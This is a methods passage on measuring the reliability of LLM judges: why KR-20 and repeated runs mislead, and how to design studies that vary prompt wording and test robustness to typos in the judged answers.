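Using a single judge and a single wording creates another blind spot. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points, and analysed the 180 answers with complete verdicts. The correct verdicts were known because Zhu had assembled each answer from chosen points. *KR-20*, an old statistic for tests made up of yes-or-no questions, measures how strongly the checks rise and fall together across answers:

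$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

In the KR-20 formula, $K$ is the number of checks, $p_j$ is the share of answers that pass check $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. The judge got 4.72% of its checks wrong, and its verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.5223. The correct verdicts gave 0.5231, so anyone who read KR-20 as the judge's reliability would rate this judge and an error-free one almost the same. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

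Two related statistics have the same problem. Both resemble a probability of correctly passing or failing an answer, but for the correct verdicts one was only 0.54 to 0.68 and the other only 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the pass mark.

Running the judge repeatedly under one prompt measures only the randomness of its output. In a pilot by Zhu, the judge gave each of 20 answers the same score in both runs, so its reliability across runs would be a perfect 1, however accurate it was.

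Zhu recommends varying the wording instead and simulated a study with 210 answers and three wordings. The simulated judge was perfectly repeatable under each wording but sensitive to changes in wording. The estimated wording component averaged 0.177 across simulated studies, close to the true 0.175, but its standard deviation was 0.183. A single study with three wordings could therefore easily miss the effect or estimate it at twice its true size. AILuminate's judge share may also be an unreliable guide to judges in general, because it is based on only three judges.

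### When is a small component evidence of robustness to corruption?

A small wording component is weak evidence that judgements are robust to typos in the answers, because it measures the effect of rewording the instruction, not of damaging the judged text. To measure robustness to typos, the evaluator has to include them in the design, for example by sending every item twice clean and twice with typos.

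The clean text is also not just another version drawn from a set of possible corruptions. It is the version against which the evaluator wants to measure the change, so corruption is better treated as a fixed effect. For a two-way verdict, let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities that the judge returns a particular verdict on item $i$ before and after corruption. Then

$$\text{mean of } (q_i - p_i)^2 = (\text{mean shift})^2 + \text{variance of the shifts across items}$$

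The left side is the average symmetric excess. If it is close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval, the corruption hardly changes the probability of any verdict on most items. The variance of the shifts is an item-by-corruption interaction. An evaluator can say that individual judgements are stable only if both this variance and the mean shift are small.

The size of the corruption effect is better evidence of robustness than its share of the total variance, because the share also depends on how much the items differ. Suppose corruption and repetition each contribute a variance of 0.02. With an item variance of 0.04, the corruption share is 25%. A test set with more clear passes and clear fails might have an item variance of 0.16, which would lower the share to 10% even if corruption changed just as many verdicts.

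The item-by-corruption interaction doesn't separate justified verdict changes from mistakes, so a large effect may include justified changes. A small effect shows robustness in the strict sense only if the unchanged verdicts are also correct.
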